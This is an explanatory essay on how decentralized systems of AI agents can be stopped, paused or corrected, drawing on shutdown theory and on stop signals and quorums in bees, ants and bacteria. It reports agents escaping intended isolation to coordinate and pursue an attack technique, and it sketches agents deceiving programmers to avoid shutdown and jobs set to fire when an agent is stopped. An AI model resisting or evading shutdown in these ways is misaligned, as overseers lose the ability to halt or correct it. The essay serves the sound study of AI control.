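# Stopping or correcting a decentralized system of many AI agents

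## What stopping means when many agents share no controller

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model repeatedly chooses and carries out actions, such as running commands or sending messages. The joint behaviour of a decentralized system comes from members acting on local information, with no member or operator directing the whole. Ant colonies, honeybee swarms, and some robot swarms and computer networks are decentralized, and groups of AI agents can be too. A decentralized group may keep working after it loses some of its members, which is often why people build systems this way. Decentralization also makes these systems difficult to stop, because there is no single place from which an order to stop would reach every member.

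*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's work as a loop in which the agent plans how to make progress, acts with the available tools, observes the outcome and repeats. *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?*, by the computer scientist Newport, describes a fairly simple program that runs this loop. The program prompts a language model for the next action, carries it out, adds the result to the next prompt and repeats. The model only produces text. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) points out that a model's request to send an email has no effect until the program that holds the email account sends it, so someone can halt the program by revoking its passwords and digital keys, whatever the model writes.

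Reid and colleagues use "multi-agent system" to mean two or more agents that can affect what each other does or knows. The agents may exchange messages, or just share a file that each can read and write. Two running copies of the same design count as two agents.

### Who directs whom

In the most familiar arrangement, an agent called an orchestrator splits the user's request into tasks, hands them to sub-agents and collects the results. It also watches progress and, as *InconLens* (2026) describes it, decides whether to continue, change strategy or terminate. Newport explains that coding tools work this way because an agent that runs for a long time accumulates so much history that the model starts to lose track of its task. The main loop therefore launches a fresh secondary loop for one step and takes back only the result. Secondary loops can launch loops of their own. The orchestrator is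 the obvious place to begin stopping such a system, though sub-agents that are already running may carry on without it.

Independent agents each have their own task and answer to no common superior, yet they influence each other through messages or shared files. Reid and colleagues, who consulted companies in mid-2026, found that few organisations outside coding were connecting agents on purpose, but that assistants working for different employees could already run into each other through shared documents, calendars and code. This arrangement can therefore come about without anyone designing it. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) describes peer-to-peer agent systems as robust but prone to endless dialogue loops. These loops are an ordinary failure to stop, because no agent is responsible for ending the conversation.

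Many systems mix central and decentralized control. Engineers often design them this way, with central planning and free execution, a layout that *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) calls hybrid orchestration. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) reports that production systems typically combine two or three layouts. A mixture can also form without anyone designing it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026 roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages. One of them, which nobody had appointed, sent about a tenth of all task assignments during its active periods. When its activity fell, other large coordinators became more active, so even a very important informal coordinator may be replaceable.

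*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes which agents can message each other from how authority is distributed among them, because an orchestrator with specialists and a circle of peers criticising each other can have identical communication links. An operator who has traced every channel may therefore still not know which agent to halt to make a difference.

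The word "decentralized" causes further trouble because people apply it to control, to hardware and to ownership, and these come apart:

- The OpenAI agents had decentralized control under a single owner. One company launched all of them, and they communicated through a software-package service that OpenAI hosted itself.
- An orchestrator could rent machines from five cloud companies and direct every sub-agent on them. The hardware would be scattered, with control and ownership of the agents in one place.
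- In what Reid and colleagues call federated governance, several organisations run their own agents on shared infrastructure under common rules. Ownership is divided, yet whoever operates the infrastructure may be able to end everything that happens on it without owning a single agent.

A group of agents with no leader may still have an off switch, in a data centre or in a company's account settings. Conversely, Perez argues that the developer, the deployer and the infrastructure operator of an agentic system can each stop part of it, but none can stop all of it.

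### What counts as a stop

"Shut it down" can mean several things, and a measure that achieves one may do nothing for another.

- A *collective stop* is a state in which the joint activity has ended and does not restart by itself, whether or not every member is off.
- In a *pause*, the joint activity has ceased, but something already in place will start it again.
- *Correction* is a lasting change in what a running collective does.
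- *Containment* keeps a collective's effects or spread within a boundary while it still runs.
- *Dissolution* is the end of the ties and shared memory that made the members a collective, even if the members survive.

Containing an agent is sometimes better than stopping it. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) considers a test in which an agent escapes an inner sandbox (a restricted computing environment) but remains inside an outer boundary. The evaluators may want to let it run to see whether it recruits another agent, but they should stop it once it could affect real systems or people outside.

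If an operator switches off every agent on Friday and a scheduled job restarts them on Monday, the system was only paused. Lu lists other ways this can happen: an agent may have delegated work, launched a program that runs independently, or saved instructions that other agents later pick up. In the worst case, a program is set to start a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent, so the shutdown itself triggers the task. In Lu's solution, the controller keeps records of everything each agent starts, out of the agents' reach. It must disable the waiting task before it stops the agent. It also cancels pending work and schedules, and revokes access. An independent verifier then looks for running processes, pending tasks and remaining permissions. This seems right for a test environment with one responsible operator, but it relies heavily on the records, and complete records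 are least likely to exist for a collective that nobody planned.

In the opposite case, every agent is still running, but they no longer cooperate. This is a collective stop if nothing is set to bring them back together. Calling it a stop makes sense if the danger came from what the agents could do jointly, but a collective stop does little good if each agent can do the same damage alone. The system also isn't dissolved yet, because another agent can find the shared message board and take up the work as long as the board and its contents survive.

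In a third case, the group finishes or abandons one task and takes up another, so the old task stops but the collective keeps running. If the change lasts, it counts as a correction under the definition above, even if no one outside the group wanted it and it was not an improvement. People trying to correct a collective therefore have to check both that its behaviour changed and that it changed in the way they intended, because the group may have dropped one forbidden project for another.

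All of these terms describe activity, and none implies that its effects have been undone. Lu notes that shutting down an agent may not reverse changes it has already made to another organisation's system, or the release of information it has sent outside the boundary.

### Feedback, and the price of robustness

Groups without a controller start, grow and stop largely through feedback. Feedback is positive when a change causes more of the same change. For example, when a few people at a concert stand up to see better, they block the view of the people behind them, who stand up too, until the whole hall is standing. Feedback is negative when a change causes something that opposes it, as when a thermostat turns on the heating because the room has cooled. "Positive" and "negative" do not mean good and bad here, since positive feedback drives a panic and negative feedback keeps body temperature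 healthy.

AI agents can show both positive and negative feedback. METR found that after one OpenAI agent reproduced another's successful attack technique and posted the result, hundreds of agents left other work to pursue it, which is positive feedback. Negative feedback occurs when an agent sees that others have claimed a task and turns to something else, or when a supervising program launches a new worker each time one crashes.

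Positive feedback can spread stopping through a system as well as starting. If each agent that quits makes its neighbours more likely to quit, an operator may need to halt only some of them. Automatic replacement, a form of negative feedback, makes stopping harder because the system adds a new agent for each one removed.

Engineers normally want that replacement. *Decentralized, Self-organizing, Potential field-based Control for Individually-motivated, Mobile Agents* (2016) makes the standard complaint that under central control, one agent's failure to do its part could bring down the whole group. Designers respond by spreading the work, keeping spares and restarting whatever fails. But a single point of failure is often also a point where people can intervene. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (2026) says that central orchestration can introduce single points of failure and that it also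 provides "clear points of intervention".

Suppose a project has 100 agents and any 60 of them can keep it going. It can lose 40 to crashes and still run, which makes it reliable. But anyone who wants to end the project by removing agents must remove at least 41, and do so faster than they are replaced. If the project depended on a single orchestrator with no spare, removing that orchestrator would be enough.

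This trade-off is weaker than it looks, because a system could in principle tolerate any number of accidents and still halt on an authorised command. A restart program treats a crashed worker and one killed by an operator the same way only if its designers gave it no way to distinguish them. But someone has to build in that distinction beforehand, and it has to hold in every part of the system that can start an agent.

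### From one agent to many

Most of the theory about stopping AI concerns a single agent. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, imagined an agent that maximises expected utility, meaning that it scores possible outcomes, weights each score by its probability and picks the action with the highest total. The agent has a shutdown button. They asked for a scoring rule that meets five conditions:

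1. The agent has an incentive to shut down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the pressing.
3. It has no incentive to cause the pressing.
4. It has an incentive to build sub-agents and successors only insofar as these also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise it pursues its ordinary goal.

The second and third conditions are in tension, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose normal work earns the agent 10 points if nobody presses the button, and there is a 50% chance that somebody will. The agent can cut that chance to 10% by deceiving its programmers, but its normal work then earns only 9 points. If shutting down earns nothing, honest work is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 and deception is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so the agent deceives. If shutting down earns 20, honest work is worth 15, but the agent can get 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.9 by giving up one point of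 work to provoke its programmers into pressing the button 90% of the time. With a shutdown reward of exactly 10, honest work is worth 10, more than deception (9.1) or provocation (9.9). Soares and colleagues proved a general version of both failures and explored ways of balancing the rewards, but no proposal they examined met all five conditions.

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, restated the task as designing agents that shut down when someone presses a button, don't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursue goals competently. Thornley's three theorems cover a wider class of agents. Roughly, agents that prefer the button unpressed will try to keep it unpressed, and agents that prefer it pressed will try to get it pressed; agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences; and more patient agents will give up more now to influence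 the button later. An agent that reliably leaves the button alone must violate at least one of the theorems' premises.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replaced the button with a shutdown request, defined the problem relative to particular circumstances, and dropped the ban on an agent causing its own shutdown, since an agent about to cause a catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage its own shutdown. Thorstad also doubts that the existing arguments show that shutdown is hard in the cases that matter most. Staying on may help an agent reach a given goal, but if the agent also gives weight to human preferences, staying on may not serve its goals as a whole. Whether it does depends on which goals real agents have and how much weight they give each one. The theorems cannot show this, and experiments on whether agents obey can show only part of it.

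This work barely covers populations of agents. Thornley notes that the 2015 notion of corrigibility extends to new sub-agents and that his own notion of shutdownability does not. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, a forum post, mentions the shutdown of an AI's tools and "children" but sets it aside as "flavor text", which is reasonable when studying one agent's incentives. *Human Control* (2023) comes closer because its variable for shutdown covers the system "and any subagents", and it keeps the agent's decision to obey separate from the shutdown itself. Even the fourth condition of the 2015 notion of corrigibility covers only agents that the first agent builds, not a stranger's agent that has been reading the same shared folder.

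A stop works on a system of many agents only if it reaches them, they obey it, and it stays in effect after agents are replaced or restarted.

The more agents there are, the harder it is to reach them all with a stop request. If the request has a 99% chance of reaching each agent, independently of the rest, it reaches all of a group of 100 about 37% of the time. For a group of 1,000, that chance falls to about 1 in 23,000, and on average ten agents miss the message. Depending on the group, those ten may be too few to continue or enough to start it again.

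Obedience doesn't average out in the same way. Reid and colleagues warn that when many agents run from one specification, a single flaw can repeat identically across all of them. If one copy complies with a stop request or misreads it, a thousand others may do the same, so testing one copy reveals a good deal about the others, at least in similar circumstances. Cutting off an agent's computing power or credentials doesn't require its obedience, but the cutoff still has to reach every place where the agent can run.

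The last requirement has no real counterpart in the button model, where the activity ends when the agent shuts down. Every running agent in a decentralized system can receive and obey a stop request, and the joint activity may still resume an hour later because a supervising program replaced its missing workers or a newly launched agent read the old instructions.

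## Stop signals: how honeybees and ants halt their own members

When a honeybee colony splits in spring, several thousand workers leave the hive with their queen and hang in a cluster nearby for a few days. A few hundred of the oldest bees, the scouts, search for a cavity to live in. No bee directs the search. A scout that has found a site returns to the cluster and performs a waggle dance, repeatedly running forward while shaking her body and then circling back. *Multi-agent decision-making dynamics inspired by honeybees* (Gray, Franci and colleagues, 2017) explains that the dance conveys where the site is and how good the scout judges it to be. Other bees follow the dance, visit the site and may then dance for it themselves. Foragers in an established hive recruit one another to flowers in the same way.

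Honeybees' dancing is positive feedback, and on its own it would keep sending bees to a site or flower patch after the reasons for going had changed. Honeybees also have a stop signal, a brief vibration from one bee that makes another less likely to keep dancing.

### One signal does little

Seeley et al. (2011) made close-up recordings of 40 dancing scouts on two swarms. Before giving a stop signal, a bee followed the dancer for about three circuits. She then lunged, pressed her head against the dancer and vibrated for about a fifth of a second, usually two or three times in a row. Twenty-three of the dancers received signals, nearly five each on average. They stopped dancing about 36 seconds after the signals began. Seventeen then walked quietly over the cluster, three flew off, and three began piping, a sound that prompts other bees to warm up for flight.

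Dancers usually carry on after a single signal. In three more swarms, Seeley et al. recorded 525 signals during 109 dances, clustered towards the end of each dance. This suggests that the signals helped end the dances, because if signals and endings had both simply become more likely as a dance went on, long dances would have attracted many signals midway through, and they did not. Playback experiments give more direct evidence. *A Negative Feedback Signal That Is Triggered by Peril* (Nieh, 2010) cites one in which artificial vibrations of the honeycomb shortened dances by 59% and cut recruitment by 60%.

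Natural stop signals are also fairly infrequent. Bell, Hsiung and colleagues (2021), in *Responsiveness to inhibitory signals changes as a function of colony size*, counted them in 213 dances by foragers and found about 0.16 per circuit, or one every six circuits. A dancer that stops has therefore usually received several signals, generally from more than one bee, so a bee that signals the wrong dancer does little harm unless others make the same mistake.

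Some researchers dispute the name "stop signal". The vibration was once thought to be a begging call for the dancer's nectar, but later experiments found that it did not lead to any exchange of food. For *Long-term trends in the honeybee ‘whooping signal’ revealed by automated detection* (2017), Ramsey, Bencsik and Newton placed accelerometers in the combs of two hives and detected the same kind of pulse up to six or seven times a minute, mostly at night. A gentle knock on the hive set off many pulses at once, and bees that bumped into each other seemed to produce them too. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that bees make this pulse in many circumstances, including when startled. Bell and colleagues reply that several bee signals sound alike, so identifying one requires seeing the behaviour as well as recording the vibration. The two groups can both be right, because a pulse may have many causes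 and still reduce dancing when it reaches a dancer. The playback experiments support only the claim about its effect on dancers.

### Two identical nest boxes

To find out which bees send stop signals to which, Seeley et al. took two swarms, one at a time, to an island without natural nest cavities and offered each a choice of two identical boxes. They dabbed pink paint on scouts that visited one box and yellow paint on scouts that visited the other. They filmed the dances and followed individual dancers with a microphone. They could tell which bee had produced a signal in 98% of cases, and nearly 95% of the signals came from painted bees, the scouts that had visited a box.

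While the swarms were still choosing, dancers received 213 signals from scouts of the other box and only 24 from scouts of their own. The numbers of pink and yellow scouts present could not explain the difference. In this pattern, called cross-inhibition, supporters of one option send stop signals to supporters of another. Earlier work had shown that a scout that stops dancing for a site soon stops visiting it too, so the signals reduce both dances for the rival site and visits to it.

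Once enough scouts had gathered at one box to decide the choice, the pattern changed. Dancers received 185 signals from scouts of the other box and 210 from scouts of their own, roughly in proportion to the number of scouts of each colour. Scouts were now stopping dances for the winning box too. Seeley et al. explain that a swarm about to take off needs its scouts on the cluster, and dancing sends them away.

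Two more swarms served as a check, each with a single box and so no rival site to suppress. Before the decision, only 26% of their dancers received stop signals, compared with 66% in the swarms with two boxes. After the decision, the figures were 86% and 77%. The results are consistent, but they come from only four swarms, and nobody knows how a scout recognises a supporter of the other site. The paint was probably not the cue, because bees in the unpainted swarms had also signalled. Scouts may read the location from the dance or smell where the dancer has been.

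### How much signalling breaks a tie

If a swarm's scouts stay evenly split between two equally good sites, the swarm may never take off, or it may lose cohesion in the air. Seeley et al. compared three models of this situation. In one, scouts convert rivals directly to their own site. Whenever one site gains more supporters, more of them are available for conversion, so the swarm returns to an even split. In another, scouts send stop signals to every dancer they meet, and the swarm also stays split. In the third, scouts send stop signals only to dancers for the other site, which can break the tie if there are enough signals.

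Pais, Hogan and colleagues (2013), in *A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making*, worked out how many are enough. Let *a* and *b* be the shares of scouts committed to sites A and B, and *u* the share committed to neither, so that a + b + u = 1. The share committed to A changes at the rate

γu − αa + ρua − σab

The four terms are:

- *Discovery* (γu): uncommitted scouts find site A on their own and commit to it.
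- *Abandonment* (αa): scouts committed to A give it up without any prompting.
- *Recruitment* (ρua): dancers for A win over uncommitted scouts, so this term depends on the numbers of both.
- *Cross-inhibition* (σab): scouts committed to B meet dancers for A and stop them, and the stopped dancers become uncommitted. They do not switch to B.

The equation for B is the same with *a* and *b* exchanged. Pais and colleagues let the first three rates depend on the site's value, *v*. Bees discover and recruit for good sites faster, so γ and ρ both equal v, and they abandon good sites more slowly, so α equals 1/v. The strength of stop signalling, σ, is independent of value. For two sites of equal value, the rate becomes

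vu − a/v + vua − σab

Now suppose A gains a small lead by chance. Subtracting B's equation from A's shows what happens to the lead. Discovery adds vu to both camps and cross-inhibition removes σab from both, so these terms cancel. The lead therefore changes at the rate

(a − b)(vu − 1/v)

It grows if u is greater than 1/v² and shrinks if u is smaller. Stop signals don't appear in this expression. They break the tie indirectly, by returning equal numbers of scouts from both camps to the uncommitted pool, where the larger camp recruits more of them because it has more dancers.

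The remaining step is to find the σ that raises the pool to 1/v². In an even split at that point, each camp holds half of the rest, so a = b = (v² − 1)/(2v²). Discovery brings in v × 1/v² = 1/v. Recruitment brings in a/v, which abandonment exactly offsets. For the camps to hold steady, cross-inhibition must therefore remove as much as discovery adds, so σa² = 1/v. Substituting for *a* gives

σ = 4v³/(v² − 1)²

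For v = 5, the threshold is 500/576, or about 0.87. At this level of signalling, 4% of the scouts are uncommitted and 48% are committed to each site. The swarm stays deadlocked below the threshold and settles on one site at random above it. For two poorer sites with v = 2, the threshold is 32/9, or about 3.6, so the swarm needs roughly four times as much signalling.

This dependence on value helps the bees. With a fixed level of signalling, a swarm quickly picks one of two good sites but stays undecided between two bad ones, which gives it time to find something better. In a simulation by Pais and colleagues, a deadlock between two poor sites lasted until scouts discovered a better third site, which the swarm then chose. The model also predicts that if nothing better turns up, the scouts could signal more and more until the swarm accepts a poor site before its honey runs out, but Pais and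 colleagues did not test this on bees.

When the sites differ, signalling above a certain strength makes the worse site a stable outcome too, so a swarm that happens to start out favouring it can settle there. The formula also has a narrow scope. *Model of the best-of-N nest-site selection process in honeybees* (Reina, Marshall and colleagues, 2016) showed that with these rates a swarm cannot break a tie among three or more equal sites. The paper fixes this by letting both recruitment and stop signalling vary relative to what scouts do alone. Even then, the signalling needed to prevent deadlock grows with the square of the number of sites.

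In these equations, strengthening the stop signal does not halt the group, because it puts nearly all the scouts behind one site and idles only a small fraction. In any settled state where one site leads, the uncommitted fraction u must equal exactly 1/v², or the lead would still be changing. With v = 5, 4% of scouts are uncommitted however strong the signalling is. At σ = 2, about 84% of scouts support the leading site and 12% support the other. At σ = 10, the split is about 94% and 2%.

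### Stopping because of danger

Foragers use the same signal for a different purpose and aim it differently. Nieh trained bees to visit feeders and let bees from other colonies compete with them for the food. Foragers that lost a fight increased their signalling 43-fold, from about one stop signal in every twenty hive visits to about two per visit. They also danced far less. Foragers that attacked a competitor, or fed undisturbed, did not change their signalling. When Nieh pinched foragers to imitate a predator's bite, signalling rose 88-fold, and exposure to the bees' alarm scent raised it 14-fold.

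These bees targeted dancers that had visited the same place they had. When two feeders had different scents, a forager sent about five times as many signals to bees from its own feeder as to bees from the other. The preference disappeared when both feeders had the same scent, so the bees were evidently going by smell. Bees with the matching scent received between half and two-thirds of the signals, even though they made up only about 0.1% of those on the dance floor. A forager that has been attacked therefore suppresses recruitment to the place it has just come from, whereas scouts in a swarm suppress recruitment to the site they oppose.

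Hornets can kill up to 30% of the workers in a poorly defended colony of Asian honeybees, *Apis cerana*, in one attack. In *Honey Bee Inhibitory Signaling Is Tuned to Threat Severity*, Tan, Dong and colleagues (2016) tethered live hornets to rods and used them to attack bees from three colonies, at a feeder or at the nest entrance. The hornets were a small species and the much larger *Vespa mandarinia*.

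After attacks at the feeder, colonies produced 2.3 times as many stop signals for the large hornet as for the small one. Signals after large-hornet attacks were also about 47 hertz higher in pitch and ended dances more effectively. Tan and colleagues showed this effect with dancers that had never met a hornet. These dancers had fed safely at a feeder with the same scent three metres away, but bees returning from the attack stopped their dances too. The experiment is good evidence that the signal itself carries the warning. It also shows a weakness in using smell to choose which dancers to stop, because the colony lost recruitment to a feeder that no hornet had attacked.

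The signals did not set off further signals. A bee attacked by the small hornet produced two on average, and one attacked by the large hornet produced five. After attacks on five bees, the experimenters counted about 10 signals in the colony for the small hornet and 23 for the large, close to what the five victims would have produced by themselves. Tan and colleagues infer that only bees with first-hand experience of danger send the signal. Because other bees do not relay it, one frightened bee cannot shut down all recruitment, but the warning reaches only as many dancers as the witnesses can find. This rule may not hold everywhere, since *Hive Minded*, a study that compares honeybees with neurons, reports that when food quality changed, the stop signals probably came from bees with no direct knowledge of the change.

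Attacks at the nest entrance produced longer signals, this time sent by both guards and returning foragers and received only by foragers. Compared with control trials, the receivers were 2.3 times as likely to stay inside after signals prompted by the small hornet and 4.8 times as likely after signals prompted by the large one. Hornet scent may have drifted into the nest and added to the effect. Meanwhile, other bees at the entrance surrounded the hornet in a dense ball and heated it to death. The live hornet and the bees' alarm scent triggered this defence, although Tan and colleagues had expected the stop signal to do so. The colony used separate signals to keep its foragers in and send its defenders out at the same time.

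How strongly bees respond to stop signals may depend on the size of their colony. Bell and colleagues played artificial stop signals beside dancers in six colonies and compared periods when a colony was large with periods when it was small. The signals shortened dances more when colonies were large. One reason may be that giving up a flower patch does more harm to a small colony with little stored food. Another may be that bees become used to the signals when they receive many of them. The evidence is thin, though, because the result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04) when the researchers set the cutoff between small and large at 1,200 visible bees, and it disappeared when they set it at 1,000 or 1,500.

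### When the better option changes

A swarm chooses a home once, but a foraging colony has to keep changing its mind. Bidari, Peleg and Kilpatrick (2019), in *Social inhibition maintains adaptivity and consensus of honeybees foraging in dynamic environments*, modelled a colony with two feeders that repeatedly swap quality, so that the better one becomes the worse one after a fixed time. They compared four ways in which bees might inhibit one another:

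| Form of inhibition | What happens when two foragers meet | Result in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Direct switching | A bee from the better feeder converts one from the worse feeder | Highest food intake in most conditions |
| Self-inhibition | If both use the same feeder, one stops foraging | Slightly better than switching when the feeders swap very quickly |
| Discriminate stop signalling | If they use different feeders, one stops foraging | Good when swaps are rare, but the colony can get stuck if signalling is strong |
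| Indiscriminate stop signalling | One stops foraging, whichever feeders they use | Clearly worse than the others when swaps are rare |

The ranking for feeders is nearly the reverse of that for nest sites. Direct switching left a swarm deadlocked between equally good nest sites, but it does best here because a converted bee goes straight to the other feeder without an idle spell. Discriminate stop signalling broke the swarm's deadlock, but a mechanism that is good at producing agreement can also make the agreement hard to correct. Once most bees use one feeder, they stop the few that favour the other, and they keep doing so after the other has become better, which can trap the colony at the worse feeder. In the model by Pais and colleagues, a group that had settled on one option also stayed with it until the alternative was better by a clear margin.

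This result comes from a model that makes some generous assumptions. Direct switching works so well partly because the bees that convert others are the ones at the better feeder. In nest-site experiments, observers have only rarely seen scouts switch allegiance directly, and nobody has reported self-inhibition in foraging bees. Random variation might also free a real colony when the averaged equations predict it would stay stuck. Still, the comparison suggests that the best form of stopping depends on what the group is trying to do.

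### A stop signal left on the ground

Unlike a bee, which has to find a dancer to stop her, a Pharaoh's ant can leave its signal on the path. These small ants lay attractive scent trails to food, and *Insect communication* (Robinson, Jackson and colleagues, 2005) showed that they also lay a repellent one. The researchers let a colony forage on a forked path with sugar at the end of one branch. They then cut out the paper just past the fork on the empty branch and moved it to a fork used by a second colony, where both branches had led to sugar. They placed it on one branch and put neutral paper on the other.

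Robinson and colleagues placed paper from a branch without food on one side of a fork and neutral paper on the other. Of the ants that continued past the fork, 71% took the neutral branch. After touching the paper from the empty branch, 55% of ants turned back, compared with 13% for the neutral paper. The result can't be due to a missing attractive scent, because neither piece had come from a trail to food. The repellent was concentrated just after the fork, where an ant can still change course with little effort, and ants began to zigzag before they reached it. The researchers called the repellent a "no entry" signal.

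*Decay rates of attractive and repellent pheromones* (Robinson, Green and colleagues, 2008) then measured how long the repellent mark works. Its effect on the ants' choices lasted 78 minutes, compared with 33 minutes for the short-lived attractive scent. The two faded at about the same rate, but the repellent began with nearly twice the effect. The comparison probably overstates the repellent's advantage, because the researchers kept only the 11 of 24 repellent trials that showed a clear effect at the start and did not filter the attractive trials this way. They dropped the other repellent trials because they might have missed the marked spot.

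The mark may be most useful for drawing ants away from a route that used to be good. A strong attractive trail draws more ants, which strengthen it further, and this can keep a colony on a route that is no longer productive. *The Bayesian superorganism*, a review of how ants store information in their surroundings, reports that theorists had predicted ants would benefit from a negative signal before anyone found one, and that later simulations indicated it makes a colony's foraging more robust and flexible.

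### What keeps going

Nearly half of the ants that touched the mark did not turn back, and those that did were still foraging. A honeybee that stops dancing can still fly, signal other bees or visit flowers. In both species, the signal makes the members it reaches less likely to do one activity for a limited time. If the effect lasts, it is a correction in the sense used here. It is not a collective stop, because the colony keeps working throughout.

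Even the activity that stop signals target may continue. In Nieh's competition experiment, stop signals rose and recruitment fell, but the resident bees kept visiting the contested feeder throughout. They already knew where it was and did not need a dance to return. If a beekeeper tried to end all foraging by playing stop signals beside every dancer in the hive, then going by the earlier playback results, recruitment might drop by more than half while experienced foragers carried on and scouts kept finding new flowers by themselves.

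Honeybees come closest to a general stop just after a swarm has chosen its home, when scouts stop the dances for the winning site as well as the losing ones. The whole swarm takes flight soon afterward.

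## Thresholds: how a group changes course together, and how a few members can turn it

A honeybee swarm has to take off together, although most of its bees have never seen the new home and no bee gives an order to leave. The scouts coordinate the departure with a quorum, the number or density of members at which individuals sharply change their behaviour. Once enough scouts gather at one site, they return to the cluster and prepare the swarm for flight.

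Ward, Krause and Sumpter (2012), in *Quorum Decision-Making in Foraging Fish Shoals*, define a quorum response as a steep rise in the probability that members will do something once the number already doing it passes a minimum. Unlike a parliamentary quorum, which is the attendance that makes a vote valid, this kind requires no vote. The minimum can be far below half the group. Animals don't have to count to respond to a quorum or a majority. Conradt and Roper (2010), in *Consensus decisions*, point out that it is enough to judge whether more members are standing than sitting.

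*Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* (Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues, 2019) argues that majority voting is often not the best rule, because a group can either miss a real danger or react to a false one. Suppose ten animals are watching for predators. Each notices a real predator 40% of the time and takes fright at nothing 5% of the time, independently of the others. If the group flees when at least three animals take fright, it escapes 83% of real predators and flees needlessly about 1% of the time. If it waits for a majority of six, it escapes only 17%. If it waits for all ten, it escapes about one predator in 10,000. With a quorum of one, it escapes nearly every predator but flees needlessly 40% of the time.

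### From gradual copying to an abrupt switch

A common formula for the quorum response is

p = x^k / (x^k + T^k)

Here p is the probability that a member joins an activity, x is the number of others already doing it, T is the threshold and k sets how steep the response is. When x equals T, the probability is always one half. *Parasite-infected sticklebacks increase the risk-taking behaviour of uninfected group members* counts a response as a quorum response if k is at least 2. With a threshold of 10, the formula gives these probabilities:

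| Members already active | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 20% | 0.4% |
| 8 | 44% | 39% | 14% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 12 | 55% | 59% | 81% |
| 20 | 67% | 80% | 99.6% |

The effect is larger in a whole group than in the table, because each member's choice changes what the others see. Suppose a group has 20 members, who all choose again in every round with the table's probabilities. With k = 1, a group that starts with 8 active members has about 9 in the next round, and one that starts with 12 has about 11. Both drift towards 10 and stay near it. With k = 8, the same difference of four members decides the outcome. The group that starts with 8 falls to about 3 and then to none, while the group that starts with 12 rises to 16 and then to nearly 20.

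With a steep response, the group has two stable states. Small disturbances die out, but one that crosses the threshold moves the group all the way to the other state. A group can stop an activity this way as well as start one. Ward, Krause and Sumpter found that sticklebacks (small shoaling fish) followed a quorum rule both when they moved to a patch of food and when they left it.

A group can also switch collectively without steep individual responses. *Consensus Formation and Change are Enhanced by Neutrality* (Sontag, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) shows that members who consider at most one other member at a time can still form a firm consensus if they are allowed to be neutral for a while. The uncommitted scouts in the bee models have a similar role.

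### Ants that start carrying and bees that prepare to fly

Rock ants (*Temnothorax albipennis*) live in small crevices and have to move when their nest is damaged. A scout that finds a promising crevice leads a single nestmate to it, a slow procedure called tandem running. The follower learns the route, inspects the site herself and may then lead others. When a scout meets enough nestmates at the new site, she stops leading and starts carrying ants and brood there. *Quorum sensing, recruitment, and collective decision-making during colony emigration by the ant Leptothorax albipennis* (Pratt, Mallon and colleagues, 2002) reported that carrying is about three times as fast as tandem running.

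The switch from tandem runs to carrying affects how the colony decides as well as how fast it moves. A follower in a tandem run can judge the site for herself, whereas a carried ant has little say in where she is going. The colony is still gathering judgements until it reaches the quorum, after which it mostly acts on a decision.

The ants' quorum threshold makes a premature move unlikely but does not rule it out. *Information Certainty Determines Social and Private Information Use in Ants* fitted a quorum formula with an extra term for the probability that an ant starts carrying nestmates to a site where she has met none.

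*Speed versus accuracy in decision-making ants* describes how the threshold sets the balance between speed and accuracy. A high quorum means that many ants have found the site suitable, but it takes time to reach. Franks, Dornhaus and colleagues (2003), in *Speed versus accuracy in collective decision making*, found that ants in harsh conditions lowered their quorum, moved sooner and chose the worse site more often. A colony can still correct a hurried choice. An experiment listed on BIO5's *Anna R Dornhaus* page found that colonies kept surveying after they had settled, and left an intact nest when they found a sufficiently better one.

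*Group Decision Making in Honey Bee Swarms*, in *American Scientist*, describes a swarm in July 1997 whose scouts danced to report possible nest sites for about 16 hours over three days. They reported 11 sites in the first half of that time, and in the last few hours every dance was for the same one. The bees could have been waiting for the dances to agree, as it first appears, or for enough scouts to gather at the site.

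Seeley and Visscher (2004), in *Quorum sensing during nest-site selection by honeybee swarms*, tested whether a swarm's decision depends on the number of scouts at a nest site or on agreement among the scouts dancing for it. They compared a single nest box with five good ones placed close together, which spread the visiting scouts over five entrances. With five boxes, the scouts danced for the site as usual, but they were slower to begin piping, the warm-up signal, and the swarm took off later. The number of scouts gathered at one entrance therefore matters, and agreement among the dancers is not enough. The experiment also shows that an outsider can delay a collective decision by scattering its supporters, without removing any.

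### Bacteria, and switching off a group by destroying its signal

Bacteria also use quorums. Each cell releases a small signal molecule. When the cells are sparse, the molecule drifts away or breaks down, but in a dense population it builds up until the cells detect it and switch on certain genes together. *Computational model of collective nest selection by ants with heterogeneous acceptance thresholds* notes that bacteria use this process to regulate virulence factors, the substances that help them cause disease. A few cells that released these substances early would do little damage and might alert the host's defences.

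If each of N cells per millilitre releases s units of signal an hour and a fraction d of the signal disappears each hour, the signal levels off at sN/d, in proportion to the density of cells. With s = 1 and d = 0.1, the signal reaches a threshold of 1,000 units at 100 cells per millilitre. If the rate of loss doubles, the bacteria need a density of 200 cells per millilitre to reach it.

Quorum quenching exploits this dependence by destroying the signal or blocking its detection. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2001), in *Quenching quorum-sensing-dependent bacterial infection by an N-acyl homoserine lactonase*, took a gene for a signal-destroying enzyme from one bacterium and put it into tobacco and potato plants. The plants became much more resistant to a bacterium that causes soft rot. The soft-rot bacteria coordinate their attack through the signal, so the enzyme did not have to kill them.

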